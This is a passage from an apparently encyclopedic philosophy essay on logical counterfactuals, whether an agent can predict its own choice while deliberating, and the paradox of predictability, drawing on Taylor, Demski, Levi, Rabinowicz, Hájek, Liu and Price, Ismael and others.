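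Taylor objects that in the imagined world A returns both X, because the computation gives X, and Y, because we have assumed it. Everything follows from a contradiction, so we can prove that taking Y would make the robot rich and that it would ruin the robot. The mathematicians' example doesn't seem to answer this. They can suppose that the conjecture is false because nobody knows whether it is true, but a robot that has simulated A is like a mathematician who has just read a proof of the conjecture. The robot could still reason from the supposition for a few steps and stop before reaching the contradiction, but we would need a rule for where to stop.

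### Denying that there is a fact about other actions

Under counterfactual nonrealism, there are no facts about what other actions would have led to, only the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes. While deciding, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so as far as it can tell, several are possible. It can compare them using *material conditionals*, which are false only when their first part is true and their second part is false. For example, if it can prove "if I take X, I get at least $10" and can't prove anything as good about Y, it takes X.

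These conditionals stop being useful once the action is known. *Decision theory* borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about a piece of butter that somebody ate yesterday without heating it. Read as material conditionals, "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true, simply because nobody heated the butter. Similarly, once the robot knows that it takes X, every material conditional about taking Y is true. (This can go wrong even before the robot acts, if it proves too early what it is going to do.)

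Taylor finds that nonrealism leads to a kind of relativism. An action may be undetermined for an agent that is still thinking but determined for an observer with a faster computer, so the two will judge the conditionals differently. This makes it hard for one agent to say whether another chose well. Trusting whoever knows more doesn't solve the problem, because for someone who knows exactly what the robot will do, all conditionals about its other options are trivially true. The best-informed judge is therefore the least able to evaluate the choice. That seems a serious problem if we want to be able to tell Curley that he should have refused the $35,000.

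### Letting the code depend on the policy

Taylor's preferred alternative starts from the fact that one piece of code can't implement two policies. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, perhaps "B". It would then have read B when it looked at its code. This imagined world contains no contradiction, because B returns Y. The puzzle came from assuming that the robot could have seen A and then taken an action that A doesn't return.

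Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, on which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reject it because somebody may have predicted the agent by studying its actual function. For the prediction to change as well, the agent would have to suppose that its actual function behaved differently, which is the impossible supposition it was trying to avoid. This objection does not apply to Taylor's version, because if the robot had had code B, anyone who studied its code would have studied B. But Taylor's version requires a different past. The programmers would have written B, so something must have been different before they wrote it, such as a random event or the initial state of the world.

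It is also unclear which other code to imagine. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests replacing a function with a similar one that gives the required output, but doesn't yet state what the similarities are. (Its other suggestion is to forget enough about the agent that several choices are consistent with what remains, which leaves us to decide what to forget.) The choice of code matters in the toy program. Suppose we ask whether Curley would also have refused $20,000 if he had refused the $35,000. He would still refuse $20,000 if we only added a line to his program that refuses $35,000, but he would accept it if we instead swapped the words "even" and "odd". Both changes are small, and neither seems obviously right. Taylor agrees that the alternative code is underdetermined, but thinks the choice doesn't matter in most decision problems.

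Abram Demski, another writer on decision theory, raised a stronger objection in reply to Taylor. Suppose an agent has often had to choose between going left, which has always paid 10, and going right, which pays 5. Its code will send it left again. To assess going right, it has to imagine having code that would go right despite this experience. The most probable world containing such an agent might be very different from ours, one where going right is likely to pay 100. The agent would then go right, even though doing so actually pays 5. Demski suspects that such an agent might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, though he concedes that this part of the argument is loose.

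Taylor answers that logical counterfactuals require imagining something even stranger, that an agent which always picks the best option goes right when left is clearly better. It is easier to imagine that the agent wants something else or doesn't always pick the best option. That is true, but Demski's objection was about whether the imagined world helps the agent decide. A world can be consistent and still be a bad guide to what the agent would get by going right here. Taylor doesn't claim to have a finished theory, only that this approach faces no obstacle as basic as logical contradiction.

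### Demski's test for a real counterfactual

Taylor's nonrealism is about actions that an agent doesn't take. Smedes's question is about an offer that Curley doesn't receive, and Demski argued in the same exchange that a consistent nonrealist would have to give up facts about that too. Under the test he proposed, a counterfactual is real if it can be true or false independently of whether its condition is met. His example was *counterfactual mugging*, a decision problem in which a predictor acts on what you would have done if a coin had landed the other way, but the test also applies to Curley. If *obs* is Smedes's offer of $20,000 and *act* is Curley's acceptance, there are at least three ways to write that Curley would accept.

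The material conditional *obs* → *act* fails the test. It is automatically true if Smedes doesn't make the offer, so in that case we can't learn anything about Curley from it.

The conditional probability P(*act* | *obs*) also fails. By the usual definition, it is the probability that Smedes makes the offer and Curley accepts, divided by the probability that Smedes makes the offer. Once we are certain he doesn't make it, we are dividing by zero. Demski thinks nonrealists might like this notation even better, because it gives no value when the condition isn't met.

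The third way treats Curley as a function A from observations to actions and writes A(*obs*) = *act*. We can be certain that Smedes never offers $20,000 and still not know whether A(20,000) is an acceptance. Both answers remain possible until we do the division, so this notation passes. Demski concludes that anyone who describes an agent as a function has already accepted that there are facts about what it would do in situations that never arise.

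The choice of notation can affect what an agent decides. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, an agent may receive a pile of money, and if it does, it can do an embarrassing dance. It values the money without the dance at $1,000, the money with the dance at $900, and no money at $0. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that it gets no money, 0.4 that it gets the money and dances, and 0.1 that it gets the money and doesn't dance. Suppose it represents the policy of dancing as "money → dance" and the policy of not dancing as "money → no dance". If it assumes the first policy, it rules out only the case where it gets the money and doesn't dance. The probability that it gets the money and dances rises to 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, which gives the policy an expected value of $400. If it assumes the second policy, it rules out the case where it gets the money and dances. The probability that it gets the money without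 dancing rises to 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17, which gives an expected value of about $167. The agent therefore decides to dance, although dancing only costs it $100.

The mistake arises because each material conditional rules out only worlds where the money arrives, so refusing to dance looks like a way of losing the money. The essay replaces each conditional with a statement about what the agent's code would do on seeing the money, which can be true or false even if no money arrives. If the truth of that statement is independent of whether the money arrives, the agent has a 0.5 probability of getting the money whichever policy it assumes, so dancing is worth $450 and not dancing $500. The essay admits that this leaves open how the agent should know whether its policy and the money are independent.

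Taylor replied to Demski that if *obs* is something the agent sees or hears, then A(*obs*) = *act* is simply a logical fact. The toy program returns a refusal for 20,000, and this is the same kind of fact as 20,000 leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Someone who rejects logical counterfactuals can still accept this fact, because it doesn't require us to suppose that any computation has a different result from its actual one. Taylor allows that the case is different if *obs* is itself a logical fact. If we asked what Curley would do if 20,000 were divisible by 7, we would again have to imagine an impossibility.

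Taylor's reply seems right about the program. But to conclude that Curley would refuse, we also need to know that he would still run that program, and run it correctly, if Smedes made the offer. That is an ordinary counterfactual about a man's brain, which arithmetic alone can't settle. An offer of $20,000 might anger him so much that he started dividing by 9, just as touching Martin's wire changed what the wire was disposed to do. We could include the effect of anger in the program, but we would then have to know that nothing else about the offer would change how he decides.

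## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Smedes could try asking Curley, who presumably knows more about his own motives than any observer does and is well placed to run any procedure he has for dealing with bribes. But some philosophers and decision theorists think that a person making a choice is the one person who can't say how likely she is to choose each option. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends this claim, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had argued for since the 1970s and 1980s.

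Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis that an agent can't predict her own choice while deliberating. According to the weak thesis, she can't be certain that she will take a given option, or that she won't. According to the strong thesis, a rational agent has no *option credences*, which are degrees of belief that she will take the options she is now deliberating about. This rules out even a credence of 0.5 for each of two options.

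Under both versions, other people can still predict her choice. Levi also lets her predict her own later choices, as long as she isn't making them yet. She can also have conditional beliefs, such as how likely she is to regret an option if she takes it.

The strong thesis also rules out degrees of belief about some things that depend on the choice. Suppose Smedes is deciding whether to offer Curley $20,000, and is 0.7 confident that Curley will accept if he does. Curley can't get the money any other way. If Smedes were 0.35 confident that Curley will end up with the $20,000, he would have to be 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5 confident that he will make the offer, which the thesis rules out. So until he decides, he can't have any degree of belief about whether Curley will end up with the money. He can still be 0.7 confident that Curley will accept if he makes the offer, which is all he needs to work out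 whether the offer is a good idea.

### Betting on your own choice

The best-known argument for the strong thesis relies on an old way of measuring belief. Suppose someone would pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and would sell the same ticket for $45. Her betting rate is 45/100 = 0.45, and decision theorists often identify this with her degree of belief that it will rain. Spohn argued that this method fails when people bet on their own acts.

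Suppose the woman in the restaurant is now choosing wine. A glass of red is worth 10 to her and a glass of white is worth 8, so if nobody interferes she will order the red. Somebody then offers her a ticket that pays 5 if she orders the white. If she buys it for a price *C* and orders the white, she ends up with 8 + 5 − *C*, which is more than 10 if *C* is less than 3. So she will pay up to 3, which is a betting rate of 3/5 = 0.6. If the ticket pays 20, she will pay up to 18, a rate of 0.9. If it pays only 2, she won't pay anything.

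Her rate for ordering white can therefore be almost anything between 0 and 1, although nothing about her or the wine has changed. It depends on the size of the prize and doesn't measure a belief. She doesn't even have a price at which she would be equally happy to buy or sell. She would sell the ticket that pays 5 at almost any price, since she could take the money and order the red. If degrees of belief are betting rates, she has no degree of belief about which wine she will order.

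Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is sure she will order the white once she has bought the ticket. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will order the red anyway, the ticket that pays 5 is worth only 2.7 to her. To be sure that she will order the white, she would have to be certain of her own rationality. But if she is certain of that and can work out which option is rational, she already knows what she will choose, which the weak thesis rules out.

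He then repairs the argument so that it doesn't need this certainty. Before anyone mentions a bet, she is unlikely to order the white. Offering her a generous ticket makes it likely that she will buy it and order the white. So the offer changes the probability that it was supposed to measure.

The repaired argument seems to prove too much, because it also applies to the wine she will order next Friday. A ticket on that order would give her a reason to order the white, but Levi agrees that she can have beliefs about what she will order next week. We could avoid this problem by supposing that she forgets the ticket as soon as she buys it, so that it can't influence her on Friday. She couldn't forget a ticket on tonight's wine in time, because she chooses the ticket and the wine together. The argument then applies only to present choices, as Spohn and Levi wanted.

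Rabinowicz accepts that if all degrees of belief are betting rates, a deliberating agent has no option credences, but he concludes that some degrees of belief are not betting rates. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), agrees and gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. It doesn't follow that he has no belief about whether he will fall asleep tonight.

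There might be a bet that doesn't interfere with the choice. Rabinowicz imagines that the woman commits herself to trade a ticket on her own order at a fixed price, without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell, so the commitment gives her no reason to prefer either wine. Suppose she is 0.7 confident that she will order the red, and the ticket pays 10 if she does. At a price of 6 she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell, and at a price of 8 she expects to lose 1 if she has to buy. If she judges the commitment by whichever side is worse for her, she will accept it only at a price of 7, which matches her confidence. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant of which side they will have to take. He also needs a cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty, which Levi, for one, doesn't share. But the example shows that an option credence could be connected with betting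 even though nobody could measure it in practice.

### Levi's argument from pointless advice

Levi has a second argument, which is about what principles of rational choice are for. They are supposed to pick out some of an agent's options as acceptable and others as unacceptable. He argues that if she had option credences, they would have nothing to rule out:

1. An option is available to an agent only if she isn't certain that she won't take it.
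2. If she has option credences, they are her fair betting rates.
3. She would pay up to the full prize for a ticket on the option she prefers, so her betting rate for it is 1.
4. So she is certain that she will take that option, and the others are not available to her.
5. So the principles of choice can't rule out any available option.

In the wine example, she could pay 5 for a ticket that pays 5 if she orders the red, order the red, and be exactly as well off as she would have been without the ticket. (Her rate for the white was 0.6 when the ticket paid 5, so her two rates add up to 1.6, which is another sign that they are not probabilities.)

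Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't be happy to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, if the woman has any doubt that she will order the red, she would be foolish to pay 5 for a ticket that pays 5 if she does, because she can't gain anything and might lose 5.

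Levi answers that such a doubt cannot arise in his example. If she is offered the ticket while choosing her wine, then "buy the ticket and order the red" is a single option, and she can take it. If we consider the ticket "on its own", we treat her order as something that will happen to her. She could then have a degree of belief about it, but she would no longer be deliberating.

Levi seems to be right about his own example. But the price she would pay then shows only which combination of wine and ticket she prefers. Levi himself says that it doesn't reveal a degree of belief, and Rabinowicz agrees. Levi also denies that he meant to show that option credences are incoherent. He concludes that they can't serve as degrees of belief in evaluating options, and that without that role they are a "useless epiphenomenon".

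Hájek challenges other steps in the argument. Even a rational agent should allow that she might choose irrationally. And if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational, since finding that out is one reason to deliberate. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer immediately, but then she has nothing to deliberate about. Hájek also thinks it is odd to call an option unavailable just because the agent is certain that she won't take it, since someone who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white.

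### Whether option credences have any use

Spohn has a simpler argument, which doesn't mention bets. To decide on a wine, the woman needs to know how much she would enjoy each one. The red is worth 10 to her whether she thinks she has a 0.3 or a 0.9 chance of ordering it. If her probability of ordering it plays no part in the decision, there is no reason to say that she has one.

The obvious weakness is that people have many beliefs they don't need for the decision they are making. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. On some standard theories, how much someone wants sunshine makes no difference to a choice that can't affect the weather, but she may still want it. Rabinowicz adds that a diner may have had good evidence, before she sat down, that she would order the red. Starting to deliberate doesn't weaken that evidence, so if her earlier belief does no harm, she seems to have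 no need to give it up.

He also suggests two uses for it. If an option looks poor and she thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she can spend less time considering it. Her changing beliefs about what she will do may also explain why some decisions are unstable. In "Death in Damascus", a man believes that Death has correctly predicted which of two towns he will be in and is waiting for him there. As he becomes more inclined to go to one town, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and so more confident that Death is there. This makes him more inclined to go to the other town, and the same thing happens again. Rabinowicz reports Spohn's response that a theory of how deliberation unfolds is quite different from a theory of which choice is rational.

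Skyrms nevertheless built a theory of rational choice around this process, which Hájek considers one of the best reasons to accept option credences. An agent begins with a degree of belief that she will take each option, calculates the value she can expect given those beliefs, and becomes more confident that she will take any option worth more than that. If the woman starts with 0.5 for each wine, she can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. The red is worth 10, so she becomes more confident that she will order it, and she repeats the calculation until she is almost certain. The process adds nothing here, because she could have compared 10 with 8 at the start. It matters more in cases like the one about Death, where the value of each option depends on how likely she is to take it.

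James Joyce defends option credences in a different way, which *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out in detail. He agrees with Spohn that these credences play no part in justifying an act, and he considers it always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he thinks we need them to understand agency. The woman regards her order as up to her because she believes she would order the red if she decided on it and wouldn't if she decided against it. According to Joyce, her beliefs about her own decisions also help to cause what she does. Her confidence that she will decide on the red rises as the red comes to seem better, and she has decided once she is certain.

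Becoming more confident of something because it seems more attractive is ordinarily wishful thinking, but Joyce says that an agent's beliefs about her own choice are an exception because they are self-fulfilling. If she becomes certain that she will decide on the red, her certainty makes it true, so she has all the evidence she needs. He concludes that a free agent can ignore whatever evidence she already had about what she was likely to do.

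Liu and Price point out that the first part of Joyce's case needs only conditional beliefs. The woman can be certain that she would order the red if she decided on it, without having any degree of belief that she will decide on it. They think the second part depends on calling an intention a belief. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of belief in the 1920s, would have said that her intention to order the red grows stronger, and that she doesn't believe she will order it until she has formed the intention. Joyce says that the intention partly consists of a belief. Skyrms's numbers could also be strengths of inclination rather than degrees of belief. In that case they would not be predictions, though they could still be useful in a theory of deliberation.

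### Settling "will I?" by settling "shall I?"

Hájek points out that the woman has the same evidence as her friends about what she usually orders, and that she can also notice a slight leaning towards the red before anyone else could. Defenders of the thesis still have to explain why she should be the only person at the table with no view about what she will order.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, base their answer on Richard Moran's account of how people know their own minds. (The title plays on Hájek's name for the strong thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you try to remember. But if they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you normally look out of the window, and so answer a question about your belief by answering one about the weather. Philosophers call this feature of our present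 beliefs *transparency*, because we look through the question about ourselves to whatever the belief is about.

Moran thinks the same is true of action. A person asked "What are you going to do?" normally answers by considering what there is most reason to do, and so comes to know what she will do by deciding. Her friends have to rely on evidence about her. Liu and Price conclude that while she is deciding, she cannot also find out from such evidence what she will do.

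They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by making a decision, and if he says yes and leaves the toast, she can charge him for it. His answer to the second is a forecast, and if it is wrong, she can complain only that he is bad at forecasting. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. For a man who is still deciding, the second question seems only to repeat the first.

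This also gives Liu and Price a better explanation of the fallacy that Joyce identified. They think doing something to prove an earlier forecast right would be a little self-satisfied, but not absurd. But if the woman's belief that she will order the red comes from her reasons for ordering it, the belief can't also be one of those reasons.

Hájek objects that on this view an agent's degrees of belief vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, although she hasn't learned anything that would justify either change. Liu and Price compare her with Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking about it. During that time it would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she doesn't have a new figure yet. Gaps like this are common when changing one's mind takes time.

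The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that such gaps are bizarre, but it doesn't show that the woman must have one. Suppose her phone has a record of her last hundred orders and shows an 80% chance that she will choose the red. Liu and Price say that the phone's estimate doesn't count as the agent's own, since the phone doesn't share responsibility for her decision. But she can read the estimate and may have good reason to trust it. Hájek argues that if you learn the chance of something, or a trusted expert's probability for it, you should believe it to that degree. It is hard to see why deciding should change this. Liu and Price could reply that the 80% is only a record that she has set aside for the moment. They accept that it would still be a credence in some ordinary uses of the word, and they think many disagreements about the thesis are about words.

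Having a degree of belief is different from using it. Hájek argues against the claim that a deliberating agent can't rationally have option credences. Vavova, in her comment on his paper, instead states the thesis as saying that it isn't rational, while deliberating, to *take into account* evidence about what you are likely to do. The woman could believe the phone's estimate and still not take it into account when choosing her wine. Most of Hájek's objections are to the first claim, and they seem strong enough to justify accepting that she may have such a belief. Transparency supports something closer to the second claim, since she can't work out which wine to order from any figure on the screen.

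Hieronymi's draft *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes the difference in a similar way. A decision, like a prediction, leaves you with a view about your future, but the view rests on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. Hieronymi imagines that you volunteer for an experiment in which neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and through them your behavior. They promise not to make you do anything out of character, and tell you they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict you will go. But you haven't decided to go, and the prediction doesn't give you any reason to.

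### Answering "what would you do if?"

Curley could understand the question "What would you do if Smedes offered you $20,000?" in two ways, like the owner's two questions about toast. He could treat it like the question about tomorrow's toast and predict what a man who took $35,000 and is easily insulted would do. Or he could treat it like the question about today's toast, weigh the money against the insult, and decide on the spot.

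Curley might say "I'd refuse" either to forecast what he will do or to announce a decision. If Smedes later makes the offer and Curley takes the money, the forecast was wrong, but if he was announcing a decision, he has changed his mind and may have described himself accurately at the time.

A person with settled habits, like the butcher, can usually answer by reporting a disposition. An undecided person has little to report, so they would naturally answer by imagining the situation and deciding what to do in it. Liu and Price claim transparency only for present choices, but it seems to extend to hypothetical ones whenever people think of the choice as theirs to make. People can also step back from the choice and predict what they will do. Liu and Price quote Ramsey's remark that a person can wonder "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by "dissociating one's future self". Someone planning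 a diet may need to do that. Studies of self-prediction are mostly about such predictions, though the people who give them may really be deciding.

How much we learn from a decision on the spot depends on what was unsettled about the agent. If Curley decides by a fixed procedure, he can apply it now to find out what he would have done, as the accountant can with her advice. This works only if the imagined offer affects him as a real one would, and seeing $20,000 in cash on the desk may affect him differently from imagining it.

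If Curley's choice would have been open, deciding now doesn't reveal what he would have done. It may give him a conditional intention to refuse if Smedes offers $20,000, which makes him more likely to refuse from now on. That would be useful to know if Smedes still planned to make the offer, but Smedes wants to know about a past occasion, before anyone had put the question to Curley. Even a sincere answer today may be about a different situation, in which Curley has already made up his mind. The Molinist must also accept that, even if there are facts about what Curley would have done in both situations, his decision today doesn't reveal what he would have done in the earlier one.

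Some hypothetical questions about oneself do need a forecast. Rabinowicz gives the example of a game in which a player can stop at once, which gives both players 9, or continue. If she continues, the other player can stop, which gives both of them 0, or hand the choice back to her. She can then choose 10 each or 0 each. She should obviously choose the 10, but whether she should continue at the start depends partly on whether she would choose it. If she is sure that the other player will hand the choice back, and she thinks she has a probability *q* of choosing correctly at the end, continuing is worth 10*q*, so she should continue only if *q* is above 0.9. Frederic Schick thinks that people can't predict even the future choices they expect to face. If he were right, she couldn't reason this way. Levi's narrower thesis allows it, because at the start the last choice isn't yet hers to make.

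The case of Professor Procrastinate shows what is uncomfortable about this permission. If he declines the review because he probably wouldn't write it, he treats his own laziness as something outside his control. White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) asks whether people can take it as given that they are likely to choose a certain way while acknowledging that the choice will be theirs and that they will be directly responsible for it. White thinks the idea that they can't is partly right, but argues that, properly understood, it doesn't rule out all use of self-predictions in deliberation. That seems the right conclusion for the player in Rabinowicz's game. She can admit that a mistake at the end would be entirely her own fault and still take the risk of it into account at the start.

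The most extreme case of self-prediction is a God who knows what he himself would choose in every situation. If the counterfactuals that the Molinist's God consults included some about his own choices, one could argue as follows:

1. Before deciding what to create, God knows what he would choose in every situation.
2. He also knows which situation he is in.
3. So he knows what he will choose before he chooses it.
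4. Nobody can deliberate about what to do while already knowing what they will do.
5. So God can't deliberate about what to create.

The fourth step is a version of the weak thesis, and Hájek would reject it for the same reason that he thinks someone who is certain to order the red can still order the white. God might also not need to deliberate, if he sees at once what there is most reason to do. But then he would know his choice from his reasons and wouldn't have to look up a separate fact about himself. A Molinist's simplest reply is to limit the facts that God consults to those about creatures. This avoids the argument, but it means that before God decides, he can't look up the choices of at least one free agent, himself.

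## Whether a prediction survives being told to the agent

The woman in the restaurant will order the fish if her friend keeps quiet, and the lamb if he remarks that she always has the fish. Suppose she is so contrary that she would order the fish if he told her she would have the lamb. Her friend may understand all this perfectly and still be unable to tell her correctly what she will order.

Some people see this kind of defiance as evidence of free will, but a simple machine with nothing free or random about it can also do the opposite of what is predicted. *Fixed points and free will* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that if physics determines everything, someone should be able to tell him whether he will raise his arm in five seconds, after allowing for all his reactions to hearing the prediction. He says he would then do the opposite. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive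 Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a green light when given the prediction "red" and a red light when given "green".

The *paradox of predictability* arises when a perfect predictor has to tell the box what it will do. Each of these claims looks plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. The laws of nature and the state of the world at some earlier time together determine which light the box will flash.
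2. A predictor in the same world could know those laws and that state, and work out what follows from them.
3. The predictor could feed the result into the box before the box flashes.
4. The box always flashes the color that the prediction doesn't name.

Hardly anyone blames the box, since it would be easy to build.

### Copying a prediction instead of hearing it

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a computer can't completely predict a world that it belongs to, which amounts to giving up the claim about what the predictor could work out. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at the agent instead of the computer. In his version, nobody announces anything. The woman cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about what she eats. She also knows all the information that the predictor is using, and she has the means to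 work out whatever follows from it before she orders. The argument is then short:

1. Suppose the predictor's information is true and implies that she will order the fish.
2. She can work this out too, so she orders the lamb.
3. The information therefore implied something false, so it wasn't all true.
4. The same goes for the lamb, so no true information of this kind implies either order.

Scriven thought this more serious than the familiar problem that announcing a prediction can make it false. A psychologist can avoid that problem by keeping the prediction secret, but here the psychologist has no prediction to keep secret. Scriven thought that we could still explain her order exactly afterwards, and he didn't conclude that it has no cause. He concluded that we should stop taking determinism to mean that everything is predictable.

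David Lewis and his co-author Richardson objected in 1966 to Scriven's assumption that the predictor and the woman could both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through her calculations to finish the prediction, and she has to work through the predictor's to copy it, so the more one calculates, the more the other has to. A much faster predictor can follow her reasoning up to the moment when she has to order and get the answer right, but if she is much faster, she can copy the prediction and defy it.

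This seems to be the right answer to Scriven. In a deterministic world, a complete enough description does imply what she will order, so his argument shows at most that she couldn't work out everything the description implies. But the reply doesn't help with the box, which receives the prediction and flashes the other light without calculating anything. And as Ismael notes, the predictor can have unlimited time and computing power.

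People can behave like the box, and Scriven suggested a way to demonstrate it. One person announces a guess about whether another will turn his head left or right, and the second person turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have had to announce "left" or "right", so each guess has a one in two chance of matching the predictor's. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so the second person has almost certainly defied at least one announcement that the predictor would have made.

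### Predictors inside and outside the world

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst credits Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with emphasizing that the predictor's answer is itself a physical event. Suppose the predictor finds that neither answer would come true, and enters "red" by default. An *external* predictor, which is outside the world and can't affect anything in it, can work out that the first predictor will enter "red" and that the box will flash green. An *embedded* predictor is inside the world, so the laws determine both what it enters and what the box does, but determinism doesn't guarantee that the two will match.

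On this account, a predictor inside the world can't always feed a correct result into the box. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that the predictor may still have the correct answer, "green", stored in its memory, but it can't reveal this answer without making it wrong. In everyday cases, an onlooker who says nothing is close enough to an external predictor.

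Ismael goes further and denies that any predictor inside the world could know enough. In Newton's physics, no list of past events determines a later one, because a body not on the list could always interfere. The list would also have to state that it is complete, which nobody inside the world can observe. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some influences that could not have reached the predictor when it made its prediction can reach the box by the time it flashes.

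Dorst raises the good objection that the predictor could guess that its list is complete. If the guess were right, the predictor would have all the information it needed, whether or not we call this knowledge, and the paradox would return. Distant influences also seem unlikely to be what matters, since someone who knows only how the box's wiring works has the same problem. Ismael's other point, which applies to this person too, is that every way of calculating what the box will do has to include the prediction that goes into it, so the predictor first has to predict its own prediction. The physicist Rovelli, in a commentary, agrees that we can't separate knowledge of the future from the effect of having that knowledge.

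Dorst prefers Ismael's earlier answer, in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), that the predictor can't know the laws of nature if such a box lies in its future. If laws are only summaries of everything that ever happens, the box's behavior is part of what they summarize. A supposed law that led the predictor to a false prediction would be a bad summary, and so not a law. But this answer requires a large claim about time. Dorst acknowledges that it works only if future events don't exist yet, because otherwise there would already be a fact about what the correct summary is.

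Dorst also reports a simpler response from Garrett and Joaquin (2021). In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, they hold that there is nothing to explain, because it is logically impossible for a predictor that is always right to meet a box that always proves it wrong. Dorst agrees that we can't insist on an explanation but would still prefer one.

Victor Gijsbers tries to explain the paradox by *undecidability*, which means that no method can answer every question of certain kinds. According to Rummens, Gijsbers constructs a case where undecidability is essential and claims that it underlies every version of the paradox. On that view, we should stop assuming that the predictor could always calculate the answer. Rummens replies that some clear cases are fully decidable, and the box seems to be one of them. Once we know that the predictor enters "red" by default, anyone, including the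 predictor, can work out the rest.

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács (2024) uses the paradox to argue that "scientific determinism" is false. This can be right only if scientific determinism includes a claim about predictability, because the box is deterministic.

### What the agent would be right to believe

The Scottish neuroscientist Donald MacKay thought that even a correct and secret forecast has a peculiar status for the person it is about. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, reconstructs the argument. MacKay assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is completely deterministic, and that an observer has an instrument that can read every detail of it. Applied to the woman's order, the argument is:

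1. What she believes depends on the state of her brain, so any change in her beliefs is a change in her brain.
2. The observer reads her brain before she has heard any forecast, and correctly works out that she will order the fish.
3. If she came to believe the forecast, her brain would no longer be in the state that the observer read.
4. So, before she makes up her mind, there is no forecast that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

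MacKay said that the forecast has no "unconditional claim" to her assent. The observer is right to accept the forecast, and she can agree after dinner that it was correct, but until she decides, the matter is open for her. He thought this openness was enough for her to be free and responsible.

The observer might allow for the effect of telling her, and find a forecast that would come true if she believed it. MacKay accepted that she would then be right to believe it, but denied that she would be wrong to disbelieve it, since her disbelief would make it false. William Hasker asked about a forecast that also includes the correct prediction that she will believe it. MacKay gave the same answer, and Hasker complained that nothing could then meet MacKay's standard. Coghill adds that someone can be logically free to disbelieve a forecast without being able to. He says he would certainly believe,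 for example, a forecast that he will have a full English breakfast without beans.

A more basic problem for MacKay is that his conclusion holds only for choices that depend on what the person believes about them. A man who can't stand beans will order breakfast without them whether he believes a forecast of this, disbelieves it or never hears it. He would therefore be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it, although he hasn't ordered yet. Hearing the forecast changes his brain, so a complete description of his brain would be out of date, but the prediction about his breakfast can still be correct.

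Coghill also accuses MacKay of a *modal fallacy*. Let *B* be the state of the woman's brain and *A* her ordering the fish. Determinism supports "necessarily, if *B*, then *A*", or □(*B* → *A*), but not "if *B*, then necessarily *A*", or *B* → □*A*. MacKay held that her order is inevitable for the observer but not for her. Coghill replies that everyone, including the woman, should accept the first conditional, and that nobody is entitled to call the order itself inevitable. The supposed contrast between her and the observer then disappears. Coghill thinks a repaired version of MacKay's argument could still succeed.

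This criticism of what MacKay wrote about inevitability is fair. But his two tests, whether she would be right to believe the forecast and wrong to disbelieve it, don't involve necessity, so he could have left inevitability out. The remaining claim, that the forecast "fish" can be true of the woman as long as she doesn't hear it, is true but fairly modest.

### What an onlooker can still predict

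Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) puts the problem in a more general form. Researchers have a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. The researchers then decide to show one to Bob, who is a rebel. If the machine gives a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if it gives less than 50%, he does. The following assumptions can't all hold:

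- **Prediction:** there is a process that accurately predicts the result of any process.
- **Rebellion:** there is a process that, when it receives a prediction of its own behavior, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** someone can successfully run the two together, feeding the prediction to the rebel.

Askell compares other puzzles with the same structure. In the halting problem, people give up the assumption that corresponds to Prediction, because no method can tell in every case whether a program will stop. When a time traveler tries to kill his grandfather, they usually give up Rebellion and say that something will stop him. Hardly anyone gives up Co-implementation, because there is usually no independent reason why the two processes couldn't run together. In Bob's case, Askell is inclined to give up Prediction. She concludes that we can't always predict a free agent who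 uses a fixed procedure, even with full information. She doubts that this should worry us much, because in these cases the prediction affects the action being predicted.

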